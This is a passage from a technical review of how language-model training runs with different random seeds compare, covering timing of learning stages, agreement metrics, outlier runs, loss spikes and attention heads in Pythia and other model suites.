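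Much of the agreement in age of acquisition comes from word frequency, which alone explains 76% of the variation and is the same in all five runs because they share the same text. The halfway rule can also assign an early age to a token that the model never really learns. Among the 122 tokens that were both extremely improbable given the preceding four tokens and apparently acquired very early, 89% reached their lowest surprisal within the first 1,000 steps and then rose substantially in surprisal.

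Each run saw the text in a different order, so a sudden rise or fall at the same step in all five cannot come from the particular examples in that batch. Chang and colleagues argue that the cause must be that the model and its optimizer at that step differ systematically from their state at step 0, and they suggest that some abilities can only develop after others. This is a reasonable reading, but the learning rate also differs systematically between step 0 and later steps, and all five runs followed the same schedule.

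### How much of the timing comes from the schedule

Most language-model runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak, and afterwards let it decay. Small early updates help to prevent instability, but they also delay learning. If the climb is linear and lasts W steps, the learning rates up to step t (for t no greater than W) add up to the equivalent of

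t² / (2W)

steps at the peak rate. In the PolyPythias runs, the warm-up ends near step 2,000. By step 100 a model has had the equivalent of only 2.5 full-rate steps, and by step 1,000 it has had 250. Every seed goes through this slow start on the same timetable, and every seed also has the same batch size and data source. The shared onset near step 1,000 could therefore be partly a product of the recipe. Batch size alone can move an onset a long way, as Aoyama and colleagues' rule for induction heads shows.

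The BERT and GPT-2 runs are evidence against the simplest version of this worry, which is that learning takes off when the warm-up ends. Their warm-ups lasted 10,000 steps.

| Runs | Warm-up ends | Event near step 1,000 | Full-rate steps by then | Tokens by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | About 2,000 | Probe scores start to climb | 250 | 2.1 billion |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' BERT runs | 10,000 | Probe scores start to climb | 50 | About 13 million |
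| Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 runs | 10,000 | Predictions closest to word frequencies | 50 | 33 million |

In the two suites with long warm-ups, these changes came when the learning rate was a tenth of its peak. The BERT probing curves stop rising steeply at step 10,000, when the warm-up ends, but the PolyPythias curves level off at about the same step, long after their warm-up has ended.

The evidence from subspace angles is mixed. In the PolyPythias runs, the angles roughly follow the learning-rate schedule, peaking near step 2,000 and then declining. But in the BERT runs, the angle between successive checkpoints stayed at about 45° from step 1,000 to step 10,000, even though the learning rate rose tenfold and the checkpoints were evenly spaced. The higher learning rate evidently did not produce proportionally larger changes in the encoding.

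These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the warm-up, because the suites also differ in architecture, training objective, text and batch size, and these differences could cancel out. Van der Wal and colleagues call it remarkable that their phases occur at the same time as BERT's. The phases coincide when measured in training steps, but by step 10,000 a PolyPythias model has trained on about 21 billion tokens, roughly 160 times the 133 million for the retrained BERT models.

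Michaelov and colleagues' results suggest that the match in steps is partly a coincidence. They modelled each checkpoint's predictions as a weighted combination of word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context, and found three phases in every model. The weight on frequency first rises, then falls as the weight on 5-grams grows, and finally both level off. But the models trained on OpenWebText, including the Mistral runs, generally entered these phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each of their steps contained only a quarter as many tokens. The phases therefore came in the same order across architectures and datasets, but their timing differed in both steps and tokens.

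Within one training recipe, changing the seed barely changes when the stages occur, but step 1,000 has no special significance in other recipes. A direct test would train the same seeds with several warm-up lengths and keep everything else fixed. If the onset depended only on the summed learning rate, lengthening the PolyPythias warm-up from 2,000 steps to 8,000 would move an onset at step 1,000 to step 2,000, because the sum would be the same at both points (1,000² / 4,000 = 2,000² / 16,000 = 250). If the onset stayed at step 1,000, the number of updates would matter more than their size.

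## Whether repeated runs make the same predictions

Runs that pass through the same stages at the same steps can make different predictions. For example, two runs that each get 60% of a test's questions right might share only a third of their correct answers.

Sellam and colleagues found that BERT runs with similar accuracy can differ in gender bias. They built a system on each of their 25 BERT runs to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy varied little across runs, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points. But the correlation between the system's gender bias for each occupation and the real proportions of men and women in that job ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this range comes from training the classifier added to BERT, but they attribute a large part of it to BERT's own seed.

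### Agreement on multiple-choice answers

The simplest comparison counts how often two runs choose the same answer. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two runs agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each run gave each answer as often as it does now, but independently of the other run. If two runs agree on 80% of questions and p_e is 50%, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. κ is 1 when the runs give identical answers and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

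van der Wal and colleagues computed κ between each PolyPythias run and the run of the same size with seed 0. It peaks at about 0.7 near step 1,000, falls to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stays there until the end of training. On a test with four equally popular options, these values would correspond to agreement on 77.5% and 62.5% of the questions.

Agreement (κ) between each run and its own final checkpoint climbs to about 0.5 by step 1,000, stays level until step 10,000 and then rises again. At step 10,000, a run agrees with its own final answers about as well as it agrees with another seed. After that, each run gets closer to its own final answers, but agreement between runs does not increase.

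The early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge, because accuracy has barely begun to rise at step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs are choosing the same wrong default answer. They did not test this, but it is plausible because a model that has learned little beyond word frequencies would favour the option with the most common words, which is the same for every seed.

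κ has other weaknesses, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out. It does not adjust for accuracy, and two good models must agree often simply because both are often right. They propose a different chance level for models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options:

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

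Two runs that are each right on 60% of four-option questions, and otherwise unrelated, would agree on 41.3% of them. Ordinary κ, which assumes a chance level of 25%, would be 0.22 for these runs. If they agreed on 62.5% of questions instead, κ would be 0.5, but the corrected score, which uses 41.3% as the chance level, would be only 0.36. κ can therefore stay the same when the overlap between two runs' mistakes changes, if their accuracy changes at the same time.

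κ also ignores probabilities. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that assign (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) to a pair of options. κ counts this as a disagreement, although the models are almost identical. It counts (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) as full agreement.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

Other studies correlate the surprisals that two runs give to the same tokens, rather than comparing the runs' top answers. Chang and colleagues report correlations above 0.95 between their GPT-2 runs after step 1,000. Michaelov and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards, even between a transformer and a Mamba or RWKV model.

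Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, object that such correlations can be high when predictions differ and low when they are nearly the same. Take two unigram models that differ only in temperature, a setting that makes a distribution sharper or flatter. If f(w) is the frequency of word w, a unigram model with temperature T gives it the probability f(w)^(1/T) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its surprisal is then

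(1/T) · [−log f(w)] + log Z

which is a straight-line function of the surprisal at temperature 1. The correlation between the two models is therefore perfect, however different their temperatures. With three words of frequency 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The second model is much more confident, but the correlation does not register it.

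Untrained networks give every token nearly the same probability, with a little random noise. Two such networks therefore have almost identical distributions, but their surprisals have a correlation near zero because the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other.

Surprisal also depends only on the token that actually came next, so two runs can give that token the same probability and divide the remaining probability quite differently among other tokens. Another reason to expect high correlations is that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together account for up to 98% of the variance in the predictions of Michaelov and colleagues' models, so any two models that have learned these regularities will correlate strongly.

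### Comparing whole distributions

Fehlauer and colleagues instead compare the full list of next-token probabilities. For one context, let p and q be the distributions that two runs produce. Their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) )

with the sum over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For the two unigram models above it is 0.19 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The convergence of a set of runs is the negative of its average:

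convergence = −E[ KL(p ‖ q) ]

where the average runs over pairs of seeds and over contexts. The highest possible value is zero, and a rising curve means that the runs are becoming more alike.

One study measured convergence in five PolyPythias runs at each of five model sizes, which gives ten pairs per size. The contexts covered 4,662 tokens from a part of the Pile that the models had not trained on. The study used checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two up to 512, and then at steps doubling from 1,000 to 128,000, so the boundaries between its four phases are approximate.

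| Phase | Steps | Similarity between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Nearly equal for all tokens |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises steeply | Approach overall word frequencies |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls steeply | Begin to depend on context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Depend increasingly on context |

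Little happens in the uniform phase, probably because the learning rate is still tiny. The runs then converge because they all approach the word frequencies of the Pile, which do not depend on the seed. They diverge when they start to use context, so each run must at first use it differently. Comparing contexts supports this explanation, since convergence is about equal in all of them during the first two phases and varies widely from the third phase on.

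Two checks suggest that the pattern extends beyond next-token prediction in Pythia models. One used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence each. Fehlauer and colleagues rescaled each run's probabilities for the two sentences to add up to 1 and computed the KL divergence between runs. The curves broadly followed the same phases. The other check used the MultiBERTs' predictions for masked words, which also showed a sharp divergence and a slow reconvergence. The early checkpoints of those runs are too widely spaced to show the first two phases or to date the start of the divergence.

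Kappa (κ) and KL convergence both show that runs are most alike early in training, when the models have learned little, but the two measures peak at different times. Fehlauer and colleagues say that other measures of agreement are also highest during the sharp-convergence phase. In the same family of models, however, κ peaks near step 1,000, well into the sharp-divergence phase. This may be because κ depends only on which option ranks first, and two distributions can diverge for some time before the ranking of a few answers changes.

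After step 10,000, κ stays level while the larger models' distributions slowly become more alike. These results are compatible. For example, if one run assigns two options probabilities of (0.3, 0.7) and later (0.45, 0.55), while another assigns them (0.7, 0.3) and later (0.55, 0.45), the KL divergence between the runs falls from 0.34 to 0.02 nats, but they still choose different answers.

### How runs can improve and grow apart

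The loss of the Pythia models falls throughout the sharp-divergence phase, so each run's predictions get closer to the true distribution of text while moving further from those of other runs. This can happen because two runs can differ from the true distribution in different ways.

Suppose three words can follow a context, with true probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Two untrained models both predict (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Each has an expected loss of log 3, or 1.099 nats, and the KL divergence between them is 0. Later one model predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the other (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Both have learned how likely the first word is, but they have made opposite mistakes about the other two. Each model's loss is now

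−0.6 · log 0.6 − 0.2 · log 0.3 − 0.2 · log 0.1 ≈ 1.008 nats

which is an improvement, and the KL divergence between them is

0.3 · log(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.220 nats

An identity that Heskes published in 1998, and that *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) restates, splits the expected loss into three parts. Write y for the true distribution, q for the prediction of a randomly chosen run, and c for the runs' centre, which is the geometric mean of their predictions, rescaled to add up to 1. Then

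expected loss = H(y) + KL(y ‖ c) + E[ KL(c ‖ q) ]

H(y) is the entropy of the text, or noise, which no model can remove. The middle term is the bias, the distance from the truth to the centre. The last is the variance, the average distance from the centre to the individual runs. In the example, with figures rounded, the parts are:

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
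| Both models uniform | 0.950 | 0.148 | 0 | 1.099 |
| After some learning | 0.950 | 0.002 | 0.055 | 1.008 |

The loss falls because the bias shrinks by more than the variance grows. Something similar must happen in the Pythia models between steps 256 and 2,000, when their loss falls while the runs separate. The identity also limits how long this can continue, because the variance can never exceed the gap between the loss and the noise. Runs that came close to the true distribution would therefore have to come close to each other.

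When runs disagree because of variance, averaging their predictions removes some of the error. In the example, the average of the two later predictions is exactly (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Kim and colleagues found the same benefit in their language models trained on 200 million tokens. They extrapolated the loss of a single model as its size grows without limit, and found that averaging independently trained models could reach a significantly lower loss. So if the extrapolation holds, making models larger would not remove all the disagreement between seeds on a small dataset.

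### Differences by model size and kind of word

In the PolyPythias runs, larger models reconverge faster. The smallest barely reconverge and finish training about as far apart as they started, but they have still learned something in common. They were close at step 0 because none of them favoured any token, whereas by the end they make definite predictions that partly agree. KL divergence, like κ, does not adjust for how good the models are.

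The choice of seeds probably doesn't explain the trend with size. The five runs at 410M include seed 3, one of the two abnormal runs at that size. It is in four of the ten pairs, so if anything it should have made the largest models look less alike. Goel and colleagues provide indirect support. They compared models from different developers using a measure that does adjust for accuracy, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. However, those models differ in much more than their seeds, and may share training text.

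*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) found that the random seeds used in fine-tuning cause more variance in the predictions of larger models than in those of smaller ones. The study compared predictions on individual test questions, using ten pretraining seeds and fine-tuning each resulting model five times.

Fehlauer and colleagues grouped contexts by the token that actually came next and computed convergence within each group. For common tokens, the divergence is mild and convergence settles at a fairly high level. The runs separate strongly on rare tokens and finish further apart than they were before training.

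Runs also agree more when the next word is a function word, such as a determiner, pronoun, preposition or modal verb, than when it is a noun, adjective or main verb. For singular, plural and proper nouns, runs agree no more at the end of training than at step 0. They agree more on verbs, especially base forms, past tenses and third-person singular present forms such as "walks". Agreement is lower on participles than on these other verb forms.

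Function words are also common, so the effects of frequency and part of speech could be the same effect. To check, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a linear regression with both factors, and report that it supports the results from analyzing each separately. Frequency has almost no effect before step 256. From then on, convergence rises by about 0.05 for each unit of log frequency. If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in frequency corresponds to a KL divergence about 0.12 lower.

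Runs agree closely on tokens that a finished model predicts with near certainty, but convergence differs little among tokens with a final surprisal from 1 bit to more than 8 bits. In a list of example tokens, the KL divergence is 0.013 for "ptions", a word ending that the preceding letters presumably almost determine. It is about 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the range and 2.87 for the capitals "LEY".

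Chang and colleagues had already found that common tokens vary less between runs, though they measured variation by the distance between whole learning curves instead of KL divergence. In their data, tokens with higher final surprisal also varied more between runs, with a moderate correlation of 0.45.

### Whether induction heads bring runs back together

Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training and so start the slow reconvergence. Their evidence is that reconvergence begins around step 2,000, when the models' in-context learning score also rises. This score is the drop in surprisal at a text's 500th token when the model sees the 400 preceding tokens instead of only 50. A rise shows that the model has begun to benefit from distant context, but not which heads are responsible.

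Several other changes happen at about the same time. The warm-up ends near step 2,000. Fehlauer and colleagues list it as a possible source of artefacts, but note that the three smallest models share a learning rate and still differ in convergence. This shows that size matters under a fixed schedule, but the schedule could still determine when reconvergence begins. van der Wal and colleagues cite work that found several other specialised kinds of attention head forming in Pythia models between steps 1,000 and 5,000.

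Induction heads form at only roughly the same time as runs start to reconverge. The convergence measurements near the turning point come from steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. Van der Wal and colleagues estimate that induction heads form near 2.5 billion tokens, or about step 1,200, when the predictions of different seeds are still diverging. If these heads form at every model size, as the work on Pythia circuits suggests, they cannot be sufficient for reconvergence, because the smallest models hardly reconverge.

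It is still plausible that induction heads cause the reconvergence, because when a text repeats a phrase, an induction head raises the probability of the same continuation in every run, whatever else the runs have learned. If so, reconvergence should be strongest at tokens that complete a repetition, but Fehlauer and colleagues did not group their data this way. Researchers could also switch off the induction heads in each run after step 2,000. If those heads keep the runs' predictions similar, the KL divergence between seeds should rise more than it does when the same number of other heads is switched off.

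## Outlier runs

An outlier run departs clearly from runs that differ from it only in seed. The fifty PolyPythias runs include two, both at 410M, with seeds 3 and 4. Their training loss shows spikes (sudden rises from which a run may or may not recover), and their benchmark accuracy falls suddenly well into training. Van der Wal and colleagues observed no spikes in the other 48 runs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the predictions of the 410M runs at their final checkpoints, and these two were clearly further from the other seeds than the other seeds were from each other.

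### The two-standard-deviation rule

To find outliers, van der Wal and colleagues took each run's final accuracy on the four benchmarks where every model beat chance. For each benchmark and model size, they rescaled the ten accuracies to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They counted a run as an outlier if it lay more than two standard deviations from the mean. They report that only seeds 3 and 4 at 410M met this criterion.

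With ten runs, this rule can miss bad runs because the bad runs themselves widen the standard deviation. Suppose k of n runs score d points below the others, which all score the same. Then

distance of a bad run from the mean = d(n − k) / n

standard deviation = d√(k(n − k)) / n

and a bad run lies √((n − k) / k) standard deviations below the mean, whatever the value of d. One bad run among ten lies 3 standard deviations below, but two equally bad runs lie exactly 2 below and three lie only 1.5 below. Two runs that got every question wrong would therefore escape the rule. It can catch two bad runs only if they stand out on different benchmarks.

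### Hidden states in the weights

Final accuracy also gives no information about when a run went wrong. For that, van der Wal and colleagues used a method from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, which divides a run into states according to the statistics of its weights:

1. For each checkpoint, compute 14 statistics of the weights and biases. They include means, variances, norms (measures of overall size) and summaries of the singular values, which are the factors by which a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions.
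2. Rescale each statistic to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that none dominates because of its units.
3. Fit a hidden Markov model. It assumes that each checkpoint is in one of a few hidden states, that a run moves from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and that each state has its own typical statistics.
4. Assign every checkpoint to a state, which turns each run into a sequence of states.

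If s is the state and z the list of statistics at checkpoint t, the model gives a whole run the probability

p(s, z) = Π p(s_t | s_{t−1}) · p(z_t | s_t)

and the fitting procedure looks for the parameters that make the observed statistics most probable. Van der Wal and colleagues used five states at every size, a number close to the best by a criterion that penalises extra states.

They write that in the second step they standardised the statistics across seeds for each checkpoint. Taken literally, this would set the average of every statistic to zero at every checkpoint and erase any change that all seeds share, but the states they found do follow such changes. They may instead have rescaled each statistic over the course of a run, as Hu and colleagues did.

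Normal runs pass through the states in order, from 0 to 4. The table gives the average step of each transition and its standard deviation over seeds, in thousands of steps. The 410M row leaves out seeds 3 and 4.

| Size | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
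| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

Except for the last transition, these steps are later than the ranges in the paper's prose. In the four smaller models, runs with different seeds change state at nearly the same time. At 410M, the timing of the first three transitions varies by more than 20,000 steps even among the eight normal runs, so the two outliers cannot account for all of the variation at that size.

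The states may not be developmental stages. In the 14M model, successive transitions are 33,000 to 36,000 steps apart, which is about what the method would produce if it divided a steady drift of the weights into equal pieces. Hu and colleagues found something similar in 40 runs of an image classifier, where every run followed the same path and the weight norms grew at every transition.

The two outliers enter state 2 early and never move from it to state 3. They jump to state 4 instead, and later return to earlier states, which no other run does. When normal runs move from state 2 to state 3, the median bias, the norm of the weights and the variance of the weights each fall by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. When the outliers jump to state 4, the largest singular value rises by 1.4 standard deviations, the variance of the singular values by 1.7 and the variance of the biases by 1.8. When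 they then fall back from state 4 to state 0, the variance of the singular values drops by 3.0 standard deviations, and accuracy drops sharply at about the same time.

Van der Wal and colleagues compare this to a known failure of small models, in which the singular values become increasingly uniform and then abruptly degenerate. The resemblance is loose, because the outliers' singular values first become less uniform. The analysis also does not show that any of these changes caused the spikes.

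### Whether the states predict performance

The outliers' weights depart from the normal path long before their accuracy falls, so the states might give early warning of a bad run. To test this, van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used a linear regression on those counts to predict the run's final accuracy, standardised and then averaged over the four benchmarks. R², the share of the variation that the regression accounts for, was 0.99 at 410M. At the four smaller sizes, from 14M up to 160M, it was 0.75, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.03.

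These numbers need a baseline. The five counts add up to the same total in every run, so only four of them are free to vary, and a regression with four free predictors and ten runs fits some of the noise. If the predictors were unrelated to accuracy, the expected R² would be

4 / (10 − 1) ≈ 0.44

The four smaller sizes average 0.46, so they provide no evidence that the states predict anything. Even 0.75 is not significant by the usual test (p ≈ 0.09). Hu and colleagues recommend interpreting such a regression only when it is significant, and note that it is not a forecast.

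The result at 410M is far above chance, but it depends almost entirely on the two outliers. The paper lists one "coefficient" per run, but a regression on five counts cannot have ten. The ten numbers sum to zero and their squares reproduce the reported R² to within rounding, so they are almost certainly the predicted scores. They are −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3 and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the rest. With such scores, a predictor that only marked seed 4 would reach an R² of about 0.89, and marking seed 3 as well would raise it to about 0.98. The high R² therefore shows little more than that the outliers' state sequences look unusual.

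The same scores make it doubtful that seed 3 was an outlier under the two-standard-deviation rule. The averaged scores at 410M have a variance of 0.98, and a variance of 1 would mean that the four benchmarks were perfectly correlated across runs. With correlations this high, a run that averages about −0.6 cannot score below −2 on any benchmark. Seed 3 is still abnormal because of its loss spikes and its path through the states, but its final accuracy was apparently much less extreme than seed 4's.

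Van der Wal and colleagues also learned the states from smaller models, one size at a time, assigned the 410M checkpoints to those states, and repeated the regression. R² was 0.97 with states from the 31M and 70M models, 0.96 with states from 160M, and only 0.18 with states from 14M. They call this "zero-shot" prediction, but only the assignment of states was zero-shot, because they fitted the regression to the final scores of the same ten runs it was meant to predict. The results still show that a description of weights learned from 31M models is enough to tell the abnormal 410M runs from the normal ones.

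The prediction worked only when van der Wal and colleagues included at least the first 120,000 of each run's 143,000 steps. Stopping a bad run at that point would save at most 16% of its compute.

### How common outliers are

Two outliers in fifty runs is a rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. Both occurred at 410M, where the rate is 20%, with an interval of 2.5% to 56%. This is weak evidence that larger models are more prone to failure, because if outliers were equally likely at every size, two of them would fall at the same size 18% of the time.

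Other suites provide more examples of outlier runs but no better estimate of how often they occur. When Stanford CRFM (2021) began training its Mistral GPT-2 models, many runs crashed because values in the attention calculation grew too large for 16-bit numbers. The crashes came at different points in different runs and were more pronounced in larger models. Changing the learning rate, optimizer settings and weight decay did not help, but doing the attention calculation in 32 bits and scaling it down in deeper layers did. The released runs used this fix, so their success is little evidence of how often the original recipe failed. Stanford CRFM also published its failed runs, and warned that some of the released runs may still have "structural flaws".

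*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) measured how often training diverges by running 20 seeds in each setting. It counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No seed diverged on clean text at any model size, though with 20 runs the true rate could still be as high as 17%. With noise mixed into the text, only some seeds diverged, including two of four in one example. Runs diverged more often with more noise, and larger models were more sensitive to it.

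In very large runs, engineers intervene before a spike can ruin the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents this for six language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. It defines a spike as a rise in the loss to more than five typical deviations above its recent median, and a rollback as a restart, by engineers or a monitoring program, from well before the latest checkpoint. In the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, 69% of the spikes in the first phase of training occurred in stretches that the team later discarded, so the final loss curve does not show them.

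Four of the models form two pairs, and the two models in a pair saw identical batches at every step:

| Pair | Model | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 36B, of which about 4B active per token | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Second | 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| Second | 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 |

Different models trained on the same text had very different numbers of spikes, and the larger model of each pair had fewer. Most spikes in *K2-Horizon* are brief, and not every spike is a failure. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores towards the level of random guessing.

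Depth may matter too. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports lasting jumps in the loss of some models in a family of chemistry models. The jumps never occurred with fewer than 10 layers and seemed more likely in deeper networks. A much lower learning rate prevented the jumps but led to a higher final loss.

### What causes loss spikes

One explanation is that the optimizer's steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. In the earlier valley model of gradient descent, the factor (1 − ηc) falls below −1 once the curvature c exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Each step then moves the weight to the other side of the valley, farther from the minimum than before.

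*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a model with only two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² / 2 to illustrate how this can end in a spike. The curvature across the model's valley is w₁² + w₂². If training starts at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.35 with a learning rate of 0.25, the curvature is about 9.1, above the limit of 2/0.25 = 8, and the loss climbs from about 0.001 to 0.37 over 15 steps. But the jumps also shrink w₁, and once it has fallen to 2.7, the curvature is below 8 and the loss comes back down. According to the paper, it is an open question whether spikes in large runs arise this way.

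Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, can drift into the same trouble. It divides each weight's update by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients g:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

When the gradients become small, v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, decays and the updates grow relative to the gradients. v takes about 700 steps to halve when β₂ = 0.999 and about 14 when β₂ = 0.95, so a high β₂ leaves v out of date for longer. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports seven spikes while training a transformer with 10 million weights. Before each spike, v decayed at almost exactly the rate β₂, and the curvature along the gradient, adjusted for Adam's scaling, stayed above 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 also reduced the number of spikes in a language model with 187 million weights.

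This cannot be the only cause, because the loss also spikes in models trained with β₂ = 0.95. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, used that value and reproduced spikes in models of 28 million to 1.4 billion weights by raising the learning rate above normal. They distinguish fast spikes, after which the loss recovers, from "time bombs", in which the loss looks normal for most of training and then rises permanently.

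They trace the time bombs to rounding. A language model's last layer gives each token a score, called a logit, and only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adam tends to make the average logit drift away from zero, which would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only multiples of four between 512 and 1,024. Logits of 1 and 0 make one token 2.7 times as probable as the other. If both drift up by 1,000, BF16 rounds 1,001 to 1,000, and the two tokens become equally probable.

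The experiments support this account. Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, changing only the precision of the last layer. Runs that used BF16 for both the layer's calculation and its stored weights failed first, runs that used BF16 only for the calculation failed later, and all five seeds with 32-bit numbers stayed stable. The logits grew in the 32-bit runs as well, so growth alone was not enough to cause failure. Three methods of limiting the growth also prevented failure. Chen and colleagues caution that spikes at raised learning rates may differ from those that arise naturally in larger models. The account also does not explain why seeds 3 and 4 failed and the other eight did not, since every run shares the same flaw.

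The learning-rate schedule may influence when spikes occur. *K2-V2* (2025) reports on an earlier model from the same institute, trained with a learning rate that declined throughout. The vast majority of its spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. In the *K2-Horizon* runs that held the learning rate at its peak, only 43% to 67% of spikes occurred that early. Predicting a spike just before it happens is harder. In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the size of the gradient helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when the spike may already have begun.

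The difference between seeds could come from the training text or from the state of the weights when a run reaches that text. Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batches that set off fast spikes only postponed the next spike, so a particular batch is at most a trigger. The largest *K2-Horizon* run also suggests that the weights matter. Its loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555. The team restarted the run ten times, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike, though new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. In the PolyPythias runs, the seed changes both the text order and the weights, so those runs alone cannot show which one made seeds 3 and 4 fail.

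## Attention heads and circuits in repeated runs

Most repeated runs reach similar performance at similar times, but they may do so using different internal components. To compare these, researchers first have to decide which attention head in one run corresponds to which in another.

### Why head numbers do not carry over

Swapping two heads or two neurons within a layer leaves the network's function unchanged, a property known as permutation symmetry. A layer with eight heads has 8! = 40,320 possible head orders. Pythia-70M has six such layers, so about 4 · 10²⁷ arrangements of its heads compute the same function. The initialization draws every head in a layer from the same distribution, and the training procedure does not depend on how the heads are numbered. A head's number within its layer therefore carries no information between runs with independent initializations.

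Within one run, a head's number is informative about its role, because a head can keep a role once it has taken it on. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, followed a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model whose training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads passed a test for induction heads before and after the switch.

Layers run in sequence, so layer numbers are comparable across seeds. Researchers can therefore compare heads by layer, by function and by timing.

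### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia runs

Trott examined previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. He gave every model ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and scored every head on every sentence:

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), with i running from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A_h(i, i − 1) is head h's attention from token i to the token before it. If a head's attention to the preceding token is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 in a five-token sentence, its score is 0.8. For each run and checkpoint, Trott kept the highest score of any head, so his trajectories describe the best previous-token head at each point, which may be a different head at different checkpoints.

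In all four sizes, the best score begins to climb between steps 512 and 2,000, or at roughly 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to all 36 runs, with only the logarithm of the training step as input, accounts for 95% of the variation. Trajectories correlate at 0.99 on average between two seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between two runs of different sizes.

Any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weaker evidence of consistency than they look. Trott used 16 checkpoints, eleven of them at or before step 512. Suppose two runs both score 0 at those eleven and 1 at the last four, but at step 1,000 one scores 1 and the other 0.5. Their correlation is still 0.97, higher than the average between model sizes. Correlation also ignores height, so a run that peaks at 0.4 could correlate perfectly with one that peaks at 0.8.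 The narrow window for the onset is better evidence that the runs develop similarly, though there are too few checkpoints to distinguish seeds whose onsets are a few hundred steps apart.

Size had three effects:

| Measure | Change per unit of log parameters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | −0.18 | 0.05 |
| Slope of the score against log step | +0.01 | 0.003 |
| Highest score reached | +0.07 | 0.01 |

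In larger models, the score starts to rise earlier, rises more steeply and reaches a higher peak. If Trott measured the onset in log steps to the same base, the rise starts after about a third fewer steps in a model ten times larger. These three effects are not independent, because he defined the onset by how fast the score rises, averaged over a range of thresholds, and a curve that reaches a higher peak tends to be steeper and to pass any threshold sooner.

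The number of heads may also contribute to the size effect, since Pythia-70M has 48 heads and Pythia-410M has 384. Even if heads in both models came from the same distribution of scores, the best score among 384 heads would usually be better than the best among 48. Comparing equally large random samples of heads from each model would show how much of the effect remains.

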